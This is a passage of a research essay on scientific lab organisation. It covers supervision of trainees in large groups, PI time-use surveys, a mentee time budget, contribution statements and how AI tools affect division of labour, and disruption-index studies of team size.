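More supervision is also not always better. Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and 791 doctoral students in Japanese life-science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term, so a study that counts papers during a doctorate would tend to make close direction look better. Supervisors also have a reason to keep control, because they bear the short-term loss and usually get little of the later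 benefit.

*Early career training and development of academic independence* found a similar benefit among 188 Japanese life scientists who had become supervisors. Those who had taken major responsibility for choosing questions, forming hypotheses and writing papers as doctoral students later rose faster through the academic ranks. However, the survey went only to the 587 of about 1,550 Japanese graduates who were still in academic jobs, so it missed any who had been given complete freedom, struggled and left. Autonomy may therefore help some students and drive others out, and large groups could plausibly do the same.

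A student with a busy official supervisor can still get enough help if someone else shares the work. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found that among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, people with several doctoral supervisors went on to train more students than people with one. Uneven records could explain part of this, since more detailed entries tend to list more supervisors and more students. Many trainees also get another mentor as postdocs. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications ‘more important for career than PhD success’* (2025) describes a study of more than 45,500 postdocs in which a well-cited postdoctoral paper made people more likely to stay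 in academia, while a well-cited doctoral paper did not.

### Why trainees of large groups leave

Thin supervision probably explains part of the gap. It fits the unequal pattern of joint papers, the lower survival of trainees under prolific mentors, and the link found in Japan between supervision and finishing on time. But no study here measured laboratory size, supervision and later careers for the same people, so nobody can say how much it explains.

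Competition for jobs could produce a gap between large and small groups even if every trainee had plenty of supervision. A mentor can credibly describe only one or two people as the best student in years, and eight graduates from one laboratory may apply for the same few posts in their speciality. But a general shortage of jobs does not seem to fully explain the gap, because it opened in the 1940s in chemistry and the 1950s in physics and neuroscience, before overall survival began its long decline in the 1970s.

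Large groups may also attract people who never intended to stay in academia. One Slashdot commenter said they had joined a huge laboratory so that the adviser would leave them alone, and had finished in three years. Others pointed out that large laboratories often have ties to industry, which make it easier to find a job there. These are anecdotes, but the family trees do not record what trainees wanted when they joined, so Xing and colleagues could not rule out this explanation.

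Leaving for industry doesn't necessarily mean that a trainee or their mentor has failed. Of 2,284 people who trained at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory between 1997 and 2020, 27.8% were leading academic groups, 14.5% did research in industry, 15.3% had science-related jobs outside research, and only 4% had left science, according to *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*. Someone who designs drugs at a company may have had excellent training but would count as a dropout in Xing and colleagues' main analysis. Pay also matters. A new postdoc on the standard American scale earns $61,008, and only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs, according to The Transmitter.

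A better test would compare people who trained under a mentor when the group was small with people who trained under the same mentor when it was large. The family trees already contain the necessary dates. Researchers would also need to learn what the people who left were doing and whether they had wanted to leave.

Even if large groups cause people to leave, splitting them up would not necessarily reduce the total number of departures. Suppose a small group trains three people in ten years and a large one trains twelve. At the 1990 rates for physics, about 1.8 of the three and 4.0 of the twelve would survive. The large group's nine additional trainees thus yield 2.1 more survivors, whereas the same nine would yield 5.5 if they trained in three small groups. But splitting up large groups does not by itself create more academic posts, so many of the additional survivors would take jobs that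 would otherwise have gone to someone else.

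## Time-use surveys: how principal investigators divide their hours

For thin supervision to explain why trainees leave large groups, PIs must be short of time to supervise them. Time-use surveys show roughly how many hours PIs have for research and supervision combined, but the large American surveys don't report supervision separately.

### The working week

Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, emailed 130,785 professors at the 158 American universities with the largest research budgets, and 4,357 of them (3.3%) completed the survey. Their publications and grants were similar to those of the professors who did not, so the sample is probably more representative than the response rate suggests, though medical school professors were underrepresented.

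Myers and colleagues asked professors to predict how many hours a week they would work over the next five years, and what percentage would go to each task, rather than report on a past week. They hoped this would smooth out unusual years. The average prediction was 49 hours a week. The table applies the average percentages to a 50-hour week.

| Activity | Share of working time | Hours in a 50-hour week |
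|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 37% | 18.5 |
| Raising money for research | 9% | 4.5 |
| Teaching, and advising outside the professor's own research | 27% | 13.5 |
| Administration | 16% | 8.0 |
| Clinical and other work | 11% | 5.5 |

Individual professors are often far from these averages. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which uses the same survey, gives a standard deviation of 9.6 hours for research time. The range from one standard deviation below the average to one above is therefore about nine to 28 hours of research a week.

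The first row of the table combines a PI's own research with supervision, but other surveys put supervision in a different category. According to *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (Roepke, 2019), tenure-track professors at Iowa State University worked 54.8 hours a week, including 21.6 hours of research and other scholarship and 8.8 hours in a category that combines mentoring student research with advising and developing courses. An hour spent supervising a doctoral student's experiment would therefore count as research in the table's first row and as teaching in the Iowa State survey.

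### Time lost to administration

The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of American funding agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, surveys principal investigators (PIs) of federally funded projects. In the *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), 13,453 PIs reported how they had divided their time on such projects between active research and required work in the 2010–11 academic year. Active research took 58% of that time, writing proposals 15%, and administration after the award 14%. The remaining 13% went to progress reports and administration before the award, such as getting approval for experiments.

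The 42% that PIs spent on requirements was the same as in the FDP's 2005 survey. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports 44.3% for the 2018 round, or about 12 hours a week. That round still appears to be the newest, since the 2025 *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* from COGR, an association of research universities, cites nothing later.

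People often quote the percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, correctly describes it as a share of federally funded research time, but the 2025 National Academies report that Licitra summarises calls it a share of research time. It is certainly not a share of all working hours, since twelve hours is only about a quarter of a 50-hour week.

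The figure also includes some useful work, since Schneider and colleagues accept that writing a proposal can improve the research. More importantly for group size, they counted "managing project personnel" as administration after the award. At least 80% of PIs dealt with personnel matters such as hiring, visas and evaluations, and about two thirds of those PIs said this took substantial time away from research. Part of the time that PIs "lose" to administration is therefore spent managing their groups. In 2018 the burden was heavier for PIs with several grants or more than $500,000 a year in direct costs, who can afford larger groups.

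The time scientists spend on administration has also grown. Barham, Foltz and Prager (2014), in *Making time for science*, studied agricultural and life scientists at leading American research universities between 1975 and 2005. Research time fell by about 20%, while administrative time doubled. Most of the lost research time went to managing grants and other administrative work, and little went to teaching.

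How PIs divide their hours also changes over a career. *A time allocation study of university faculty* (Link, Swann and Bozeman, 2008) surveyed scientists and engineers at top American research universities. According to Economic Logic's *what faculty spend their time on* (2008), total working hours hardly changed over a career, but full professors spent increasing time on service, such as committee work. Myers and colleagues likewise found that administrative duties often jump when a professor gets tenure, which accounts for much of the fall in research hours afterwards. A PI who has spent twenty years building a large group may therefore have less time for its members than a new PI would, and more people to divide it among.

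### Diaries and recalled estimates

The professors estimated all these hours themselves. Link and colleagues asked about a typical week in the previous term, and Economic Logic, an economics blog, declined to repeat the weekly hours they reported because such questions tend to produce inaccurate and biased answers. Professors describing a typical week probably leave out weeks like the one before a grant deadline. The FDP's PIs had a harder task, because they were answering in early 2012 about an academic year that had ended months before.

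A diary avoids much of this by covering one particular day. *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus*, by the anthropologist Ziker, describes such a study at Boise State University. In interviews, professors went through everything they had done from 4 a.m. the previous day to 4 a.m. that morning. They worked 61 hours a week on average, according to In Trust. Inside Higher Ed compared this with a 2003 national survey, in which full-time academics worked 53.4 hours.

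Professors may forget some work when they estimate a whole week, or the professors at one university may have been busier. The difference of seven or eight hours can't separate these explanations because the two figures come from different people at different times. Measuring the error in estimates would require a diary and an estimate from the same professors for the same weeks.

Diaries have the same problem with categories. The introduction to Ziker's article says that professors spent 30% of their time on administrative tasks unrelated to teaching and research. That appears to be the sum of 17% in meetings and 13% on email. In Trust reports that the meetings included those with students and that some of the email was about research, so some of the time counted as administration was probably supervision.

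### What doctoral students report

In a 2025 survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, about half said their supervisor spent less than one hour a week with them, according to Nature (2025). The proportion was 61% in Britain, 60% in Germany and about 40% in India. In the United States it was 48%, according to Nature Portfolio (2025). The reported time may include group meetings, so the share of students who get less than an hour a week alone with their supervisor could be higher.

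The British figure has hardly changed. HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020) put it at 63%. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the report's data on 1,069 British doctoral students came partly from an earlier Nature survey, as Wonkhe explains.

Of the students who got less than an hour of supervision a week, 69% were at least moderately satisfied with their doctorate, compared with about 82% of those who got more. Nature argues from this that supervisors should spend more time with students. That is plausible, but students who get on badly with a supervisor will also avoid meetings, so some of the gap may arise because dissatisfied students meet their supervisors less. Comparisons between countries lend the argument little support. In both India and Britain, 76% of students were satisfied, even though Indian students were much more likely to get an hour a week. Satisfaction across the whole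 survey also rose from 62% in 2022 to 75% in 2025, a change as large as the gap between students with more and less supervision.

The frequency of meetings may matter as much as their length. *No road is long with good company*, a survey of 971 doctoral students at two universities in Hong Kong and South Korea, stresses that meeting at least once a week is important for students' satisfaction with their supervisor. A PI could meet a student for half an hour each week and still fall into Nature's lower group. Shibayama and Kobayashi's Japanese survey also showed that satisfied students are not necessarily better trained.

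British supervisors report giving more supervision than British doctoral students report receiving. Each student gets about 60 hours a year from the main supervisor and 25 from a second one, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities*, which describes a national survey of supervisors. The main supervisor's 60 hours come to an hour and a quarter a week over 48 working weeks, but most British students say they get less than an hour a week. Both could be right if supervisors count time spent reading drafts, which students don't see. One side may also be misremembering. The supervisors' figure is better for estimating how many students a PI can take, because reading drafts takes the PI's time too.

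### A supervision time budget

The simplest estimate of how many people a PI can supervise is

mentees = weekly hours for supervision ÷ hours per mentee

In a 50-hour week, the professors surveyed by Myers and colleagues would spend 23 hours on research and fundraising combined. If 42% of that time is spent meeting requirements, as in the FDP's 2012 survey, about 13 hours are left for active research. This assumes that professors counted grant paperwork as research or fundraising, and that other funders require as much of it as the government does. The FDP's 2018 figures, which come from PIs with federal grants, give a slightly higher estimate of about 15 hours.

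The PI has to divide these 13 hours between supervision and their own reading, analysis and writing. No survey here measures that split, so this estimate assumes that half, or 6.5 hours, goes to supervision. At 1.25 hours per mentee, that is enough for 5.2 people. If the PI gave up their own research, the full 13 hours would be enough for 10.4.

The first figure is close to the average of 6.3 members, excluding the PI, in the British biology groups that Cook and colleagues surveyed. The match is mildly reassuring but may be a coincidence, because the budget combines American working hours with a British figure for students and a guess about how PIs divide their research time.

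| Members besides the PI | Hours needed at 1.25 each | Left for the PI's own research, out of 13 | Time for each member if supervision stays at 6.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 98 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 49 minutes |
| 16 | 20 | None (7 hours short) | 24 minutes |

A PI with four group members has time to supervise them and work on a personal research project. With eight, the PI can either supervise everyone properly and become mostly a manager, or keep doing research and give each person less than an hour. Supervising sixteen would take more than the average professor's entire research time, so the PI would have to stop teaching, work much longer hours or leave most of the supervision to others.

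The PIs in the 2012 survey estimated that adequate administrative support would free about four hours a week for research. That would be enough for three more mentees if it all went to supervision, but some of it would probably go elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues describe an FDP survey from the 1990s in which more than 2,500 academics reported how they had used the time saved by simpler grant rules. They put 90% of it into scholarly work, and 73% of that into research. At those rates, four hours saved would add about 2.6 hours of research, enough for two more mentees at most.

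#### Shared projects

Some of a PI's time goes to the project and not to the person. The PI has to follow the literature, check the results and decide what to do next, whether one student is working on the problem or three. The budget then becomes

weekly hours for supervision = *p* × mentees + *f* × projects

where *p* is the time each person needs and *f* is the fixed cost of each project. Suppose that the 1.25 hours consist of 0.75 for the person and 0.5 for the project. (The split is invented.) With 6.5 hours, a PI can supervise 5.2 people with a project each, 6.5 people who work in pairs, or 7.4 who work in fours. Even if everyone worked on one project, the number would stay below nine, because each person would still need 0.75 hours. Sharing projects therefore helps most when a PI goes from individual projects to pairs. It also has a cost that the formula omits, since a doctoral student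 eventually needs results of their own for a thesis.

#### Senior members who supervise

A PI can save more time by having postdocs supervise students. Suppose each postdoc supervises three students. The PI spends two hours a week with the postdoc, covering the postdoc's own work and the students' progress, and 15 minutes a week with each student, perhaps as an hour once a month. These four people take 2 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.75 hours of the PI's time a week, compared with 5 hours if the PI supervised them directly. With 6.5 hours a week for supervision, the PI can have a group of about nine.

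| Members besides the PI | PI's hours, one project each | PI's hours, two people per project | PI's hours, one postdoc for every three students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 20 | 16 | 11 |

A group of sixteen, with four postdocs and twelve students, fits into the PI's 13 hours but leaves only two for the PI's own research. This may be how large laboratories manage. But if a student still needs 1.25 hours a week in total, each postdoc has to give an hour to each of three students, which takes three hours from the postdoc's research. At MIT, postdocs accounted for most of the biology department's publications, so this supervision takes time from productive researchers. Postdocs may also be worse supervisors than the PI, or better, since a postdoc who did the same experiment last month can often explain it more clearly than someone who last did it ten years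 ago.

### What the budget leaves out

The budget assumes that every mentee needs the same amount of time, but most people need less guidance as they gain experience. Suppose that students need 2 hours a week in their first year, 1.25 in their second, 1 in their third and 0.75 in their fourth. The average is still 1.25 hours. A PI with one student in each year needs 5 hours, which is within the budget, but a PI who takes on four first-year students at once needs 8. A group that doubles in a single year is therefore likely to be short of supervision at first, even if the PI could comfortably supervise the same number of people once they had settled in. This also affects the formula's use for short programmes, including those in AI alignment, where every mentee is new and leaves before needing much less help.

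Group meetings can make the supervision hours students report add up to more than the hours the PI spent. A one-hour meeting with eight students takes one hour of the PI's time, but each student can report an hour with their supervisor. Such meetings are an efficient way to teach things that everyone needs to know, such as how to judge a paper, but they don't work well for finding out why one student's experiment keeps failing.

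The time budget also doesn't measure the quality of the PI's attention. Twenty minutes with a PI who has read the draft can be more useful than two hours with one who hasn't, and a PI with sixteen projects may spend the start of each meeting catching up. That would make supervision worse in large groups even if each member got as much of the PI's time as in a small group.

Help from other group members could matter more than any of this. If labmates could answer half the questions students would otherwise bring to the PI, the PI might spend about 0.6 hours on each mentee instead of 1.25, and the same 6.5 hours would be enough for ten people. But beginners can't give one another much of this help, and the experienced members who can are the most likely to leave soon for other jobs.

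## Contribution statements: who does what in a scientific team

A PI who is short of time has to leave some of the group's work, and often some of its supervision, to others. Contribution statements show roughly how scientists divide that work. They are short notes in published papers that list what each author did, such as designing the study or analysing the data.

### The CRediT roles

Journals introduced contribution statements in the late 1990s and used their own lists of tasks for more than a decade, according to *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021). In 2015, medical journals and standards organisations produced a common list of 14 roles, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) sorts these roles into six kinds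 of task.

| Kind of task | CRediT roles |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Conceptualization; methodology |
| Data and coding | Data curation; software |
| Execution | Formal analysis; investigation; validation; visualization |
| Writing | Original draft; review and editing |
| Coordination | Supervision; project administration |
| Funding and resources | Funding acquisition; resources |

"Investigation" means running the experiments or collecting the data. One author can have several roles, and several authors can share one. In PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers most sciences, the average paper from 2018 and 2019 had 6.6 authors, of whom 2.4 reported supervision or project administration. This suggests that PIs share these jobs, although many of the papers must have come from several groups, each with its own PI.

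### From statements to data

In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues studied 87,002 papers that PLOS journals published between 2008 and 2013, before the journals adopted CRediT. Statements usually had five headings, but authors could add their own, and the papers contained 20,667 different labels. The researchers corrected typing errors and merged labels that meant the same thing, such as "writing the paper" and "writing the manuscript". Where journals print statements as ordinary sentences, software can pick out the names and verbs. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans did this for 89,575 papers and sorted the 25 most common activities into leading and supporting work. The L-ratio is based on this division.

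The result is a grid for each paper, with a row for each author, a column for each task, and a yes or no in every cell. Suppose that Ana designed a study, analysed the data and wrote the paper, while Ben ran the experiments and helped with the analysis. Between them they did four tasks and shared one, so their overlap is 0.25. Bianchini and Coroama average this overlap over every pair of authors on a paper. A paper's average was typically 0.52 in 2018 and 2019, with tasks sorted into the six broad kinds.

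A contribution statement records whether someone worked on a task, but not how much they did. A student who spent two years on the experiments is listed the same way as a colleague who helped for an afternoon. Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors about these statements, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017). Scientists found the statements useful for learning what skills each person brought, but still relied on the order of names to judge who had done most of the work. Across more than 12,000 papers, the statements and the order of names often did not match.

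Authors also write the statements themselves, sometimes with a stake in the result. One researcher quoted in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) had written down their contributions to argue for first authorship. A PI who expects to be on every paper can easily claim a share of the design. The statements also omit anyone left off the author list, and earlier studies cited by Larivière and colleagues found that 8 to 11% of biomedical articles did not list as an author someone who had contributed substantially.

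The share of authors credited with writing depends heavily on how the list of roles is worded. Under the five headings, 45.5% of authors were credited with "wrote the paper". Under CRediT, an average of 78% of a paper's authors reported either drafting it or reviewing and editing it. The two averages are calculated slightly differently, but most of the gap probably arises because commenting on a draft now counts as writing. Medical journals also give authors a reason to claim this role by requiring every author to have drafted the paper or revised it critically. Comparisons across the change of system are therefore risky, and *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) notes that PLOS statements before and after the change differ noticeably.

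Some independent evidence suggests that contribution statements are broadly right. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which people define their own shortcuts, called macros. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) used 1.6 million LaTeX files to estimate who wrote each section, based on the macros each author tended to use. In a similar analysis, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) found a split between technical and conceptual sections that agrees with what scientists report about junior and senior authors. These analyses help check the general pattern, but they can't show whose idea a paper was, because a student may write up an idea that came from the PI.

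### Seniority and author position

Larivière and colleagues looked up when each author had first published and compared the tasks of junior and senior scientists.

| Task | Share of authors who reported it | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Supplied materials or analysis tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analysed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
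| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

Junior scientists run the experiments and senior scientists design them. Younger scientists also do more of the analysis, but analysis remains common later in a career, whereas experimental work declines steeply.

Survivor bias could produce the pattern in the table if people who only ran experiments were more likely to leave science. The table therefore doesn't establish that individual scientists move from lab work to office work over their careers.

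First authors reported more than 82% of the five tasks in every discipline, or at least four of them. Last authors, who in biology are usually the PIs, reported 60 to 68%, or about three. Middle authors in biomedical research reported only 42%. The first author is therefore usually the one who gets practice at nearly every task. A laboratory with eight students and four papers has only four first-author positions, unless students share them, so a student can have a respectable list of publications and still have taken part in only a small part of the work behind each one.

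The division of labor varies widely by discipline. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, 27 to 29% of authors reported a single task, usually experiments or materials, and 10% or fewer reported all five. In mathematics and physics, about a quarter reported all five. This is plausible for mathematics, where teams are small and the work is hard to divide. Larivière and colleagues suspect that the physics figure partly reflects a custom of sharing credit equally, regardless of who did the work.

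### Larger teams and their specialists

*Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (Haeussler and Sauermann, 2020) uses the statements from 12,964 papers to study how specialization changes with team size. The share of specialists, who contribute to only one or a few tasks, rose with team size and levelled off at around 30% in teams of 15. The share of generalists fell until teams had about ten members, then stayed at around 18%. A paper with 15 authors would have four or five specialists and about three generalists, with the rest in between. Even large teams seem to need several people who know most of the project.

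In small teams, more people share the conceptual work than the empirical work, while the reverse is true in large teams. Since the people who design studies are mostly senior, a junior scientist on a large team is more likely to carry out a study that someone else planned.

Interdisciplinary teams also divide their work more, but how much depends on what makes them interdisciplinary. A team can combine an engineer with a biologist, or it can consist of bioengineers who know something of both fields. Haeussler and Sauermann found that these two kinds of team divide labour very differently. The likely explanation is that an engineer and a biologist cannot easily do each other's jobs.

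Specialists need someone to fit their work together. John Walsh and You-Na Lee (2015) described scientific teams as small bureaucracies, in which people have fixed jobs and follow set procedures under a coordinator. They used questionnaires and interviews to ask scientists what each coauthor had done, according to *Exploring Scientific Contributions through Citation Context and Division of Labor* (2024). The comparison suits a project with fifteen specialists, but is less suited to a principal investigator whose students each have their own project.

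Size alone doesn't determine how a team shares its leading roles. In *Not Just Large*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed 150,817 contribution statements and found that fewer than half of the authors had a leading role in 36.2% of papers from Japan, compared with 19.9% of papers from the United States. Japanese teams were more hierarchical than American teams of the same size, so a PI presumably has some choice in how leading roles are shared.

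### One project run two ways

Suppose that a PI has four new researchers and wants to test four drugs, each in a separate study. Every study involves design, experiments, analysis and writing. The PI can give each person one study to take from start to finish, or one task to do in all four studies. A generalist takes five weeks over each task. A specialist, who gets more practice, takes three, but each time a study passes from one person to the next, both of them spend half a week explaining and catching up. (The numbers are invented.)

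| | Four generalists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the studies | 80 person-weeks | 48 person-weeks |
| Handovers | None | 12 person-weeks |
| Total work | 80 person-weeks | 60 person-weeks |
| Time until all four studies are finished | 20 weeks | 25.5 weeks |
| People who have designed a study | 4 | 1 |

The specialists need a quarter less work but finish later, because the person who writes the papers has nothing to write for the first ten weeks. If the PI had a steady supply of studies, the specialists would eventually finish one every four weeks and the generalists one every five. Specialisation therefore suits a laboratory that does similar work year after year. The saving also depends on quick handovers, and would disappear if each one took both people a week and a third.

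Specialization also changes the PI's job. A specialist has to be taught only one of the four tasks instead of all four, which saves a good deal of supervision at the start. But somebody then has to decide what the analyst should do when an experiment fails, and notice when the design no longer suits the data. The PI can do this or leave it to a senior postdoc or a research manager.

The last row of the table matters most for training. Three of the four specialists finish without having designed anything, and the PI picked the drugs in both versions, so nobody has practised choosing a problem. A specialist who later runs a laboratory will need both skills.

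A team of four can compromise by having each person lead one study and contribute a speciality to the other three. The contribution statement on each paper would then show one generalist and three specialists, although all four people had led a study. So a high share of specialists within papers doesn't prove that a laboratory is training narrow scientists. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people from paper to paper.

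### Roles across careers

Most papers have no contribution statement, so *Task specialization across research careers* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2020) used 70,694 publications that did to train a statistical model, which then predicted what scientists had done on their other papers. It distinguished leaders, specialists and people in supporting roles. According to *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), leaders took part in many tasks, especially writing the manuscript and designing the experiments.

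Leaders and specialists tended to have longer careers than scientists in supporting roles. This complicates the worry about specialisation, because a person with one valuable skill may be quite employable. The greater risk may be to juniors who help a little with many papers and become known for nothing in particular. But a specialist can have a long career without learning to run a research programme, and scientists who were going to leave anyway may have put less into their projects. The roles were also predicted by a model, and such models make many mistakes. The one that Xu and colleagues built to tell leading from supporting authors had a precision of 79%.

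The Japanese studies of doctoral students' autonomy are better evidence that juniors benefit from choosing problems. The short-term drawback that Shibayama found could explain why a PI might prefer to hand out single tasks. Unlike contribution statements, research on whole laboratories can include students whose work never reached a paper. An example is the study by Shibayama, Yasunori Baba and John Walsh of how Japanese bioscience laboratories split tasks between students and staff.

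### AI tools and the tasks people report

A large language model such as ChatGPT can do some of the work that coauthors used to do, such as writing code, searching the literature or improving the English. Bianchini and Coroama expected that each task would need fewer people and that handovers would get easier, because a model can explain one person's code to another. Scientists might then do fewer kinds of work, even though they would be able to do more. Easier handovers would also favour the specialists in the invented project above.

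They tested this on 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025, comparing each year with 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They adjusted for field, team size, the number of countries involved and the authors' experience.

| Kind of task | Share of authors, 2018–19 | Share of authors, 2024–25 | Adjusted change from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 points |
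| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 points |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 points |
| Execution | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | About 0 |

The fall in ideation is equivalent to about a quarter of a person in a team of ten. The average number of types of task per author fell by 0.08, after rising slightly in the years before 2022. The unadjusted average was 3.22 in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25, so the change is better described as the end of a slow trend towards broader roles than as a new way of organising science.

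The changes appeared almost entirely in new teams. When exactly the same authors had published together before, Bianchini and Coroama found no clear break from earlier trends. They think established teams have habits that are hard to change, which is plausible. If so, a PI with a settled group may have to reassign tasks deliberately to get much out of the new tools.

Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge that it is uncertain whether AI caused any of this. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so they have no group of scientists without it for comparison, and the earlier trend includes the pandemic years. The pattern across tasks is also a little odd. Participation in ideation and writing fell by similar amounts, although ideation made up only about 7% of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT in the summer of 2026 and writing made up more than 30%. Participation in data and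 coding, where the models are especially useful, had returned to its 2022 level by 2025, although it had been growing before.

However, papers published by 2025 mostly describe work done with much weaker models than those of late 2026, so the effect may have grown since. In their own paper, for example, Bianchini and Coroama report that AI did much of the programming, data curation and visualization, but none of the supervision, administration or fundraising. CRediT has no place to record this, and they propose adding a score from 0 to 5 for AI's part in each role. Without such a score, readers can't distinguish a task that a scientist did alone from one left almost entirely to a model.

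Bianchini and Coroama worry most about early-career researchers, who develop scientific judgment partly by arguing with colleagues over which questions are worth asking. If a PI works out ideas with a model instead of with students, the students lose that practice, even if the laboratory publishes more. The study did not break down its results by seniority, so it is unclear whether junior researchers are the ones who now take less part in ideation. Researchers could use the same contribution statements to find out, since Larivière and colleagues have shown how to match authors' tasks to the length of their careers.

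## Bibliometric comparisons of small, large, flat and hierarchical teams

How a team divides its work could affect both the kind and amount of research it produces. To test this, researchers have compared millions of papers by small and large teams, and by teams that do and don't share the leading roles. A "team" here is the list of authors on one paper, so the results don't show how many people a PI should have in a laboratory.

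### The disruption index

Most of these studies rely on the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 to classify patents. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the work it was based on. If it refines earlier work, they should often cite both. To calculate the index, a researcher counts the later papers that cite the paper but none of its references (*F*), those that cite the paper and at least one of its references (*B*), and those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper (*R*). Then

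disruption index = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The disruption index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites only the paper. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and papers with negative scores developmental.

Suppose a new paper has two references, one famous and one obscure. Of ten later papers, six cite only the new paper, two cite the new paper and the famous reference, one cites only the famous reference, and one cites only the obscure one. Now suppose the new paper also cited a standard methods paper. One of the six later papers also cites the methods paper, as do ten unrelated papers.

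| References in the new paper | *F* | *B* | *R* | Disruption index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Famous, obscure and methods | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.10 |

The extra reference makes the new paper look much less disruptive, although the paper's content has not changed. Moving one later paper from *F* to *B* would cut the score to 0.20, and the ten unrelated papers would halve it again to 0.10.

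### Small and large teams

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) reported that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams develop existing ideas. The final version, published in Nature in 2019, covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The pattern appeared in different fields and decades, among highly cited and little-cited papers, and when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular work.

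Wu and colleagues reported percentiles, which made the differences look larger than they were. In *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, 2026), about 30% of a sample of 5.3 million journal articles scored between −0.001 and 0.001. When scores are this close together, a tiny difference can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, made this criticism and also argued that changes in citation habits had created the pattern. Teams and reference lists have both grown over the decades, so large teams would tend to score lower even if team size made no difference. After adjusting for these changes, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors.

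A reply by Lin, Li and Wu, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), reproduced this result and traced it to counting citations for only five years. Among 676,831 papers from 2005, larger teams scored higher on the index after five years but lower after twenty. Both comparisons used the same papers, so the length of the citation window must have caused the reversal. Lin and colleagues think papers by small teams often need a decade or more to gain recognition.

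If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are zero and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) checked a sample of such papers and found that 93% did have references in the original PDF. Removing these papers from the analysis almost eliminated the reported decline in science's disruptiveness over time. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline persists without them. Missing references could also distort comparisons of team sizes if papers by small teams are more likely to have incomplete records.

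Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much such choices matter by running 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers with complete reference records. Larger teams scored significantly lower in 222 versions and significantly higher in 38. They then kept only the 60 versions that compared each author with themselves, adjusted for citation counts and used a citation window of at least ten years. Larger teams scored significantly lower in 58 of these.

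The reasons for dropping the other versions are sensible, but the remaining effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered a paper's score by about 5% of a standard deviation on average, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was 30%. Even if the effect is real, a PI who wants disruptive work would therefore gain little by cutting the number of authors.

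### The dispute over reference lists

Huang and Xie revived the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, which used data on 47 million papers. They found that larger teams cite more references, and that the average disruption score falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference counts had the same distribution as those of single-author papers. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

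This evidence is weaker than it seems because deleting references tends to raise a paper's score. Larger teams had longer reference lists and lost more references, so the deletion may explain part of the reversal. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores and describe the exercise as a check on the index, not a test of cause.

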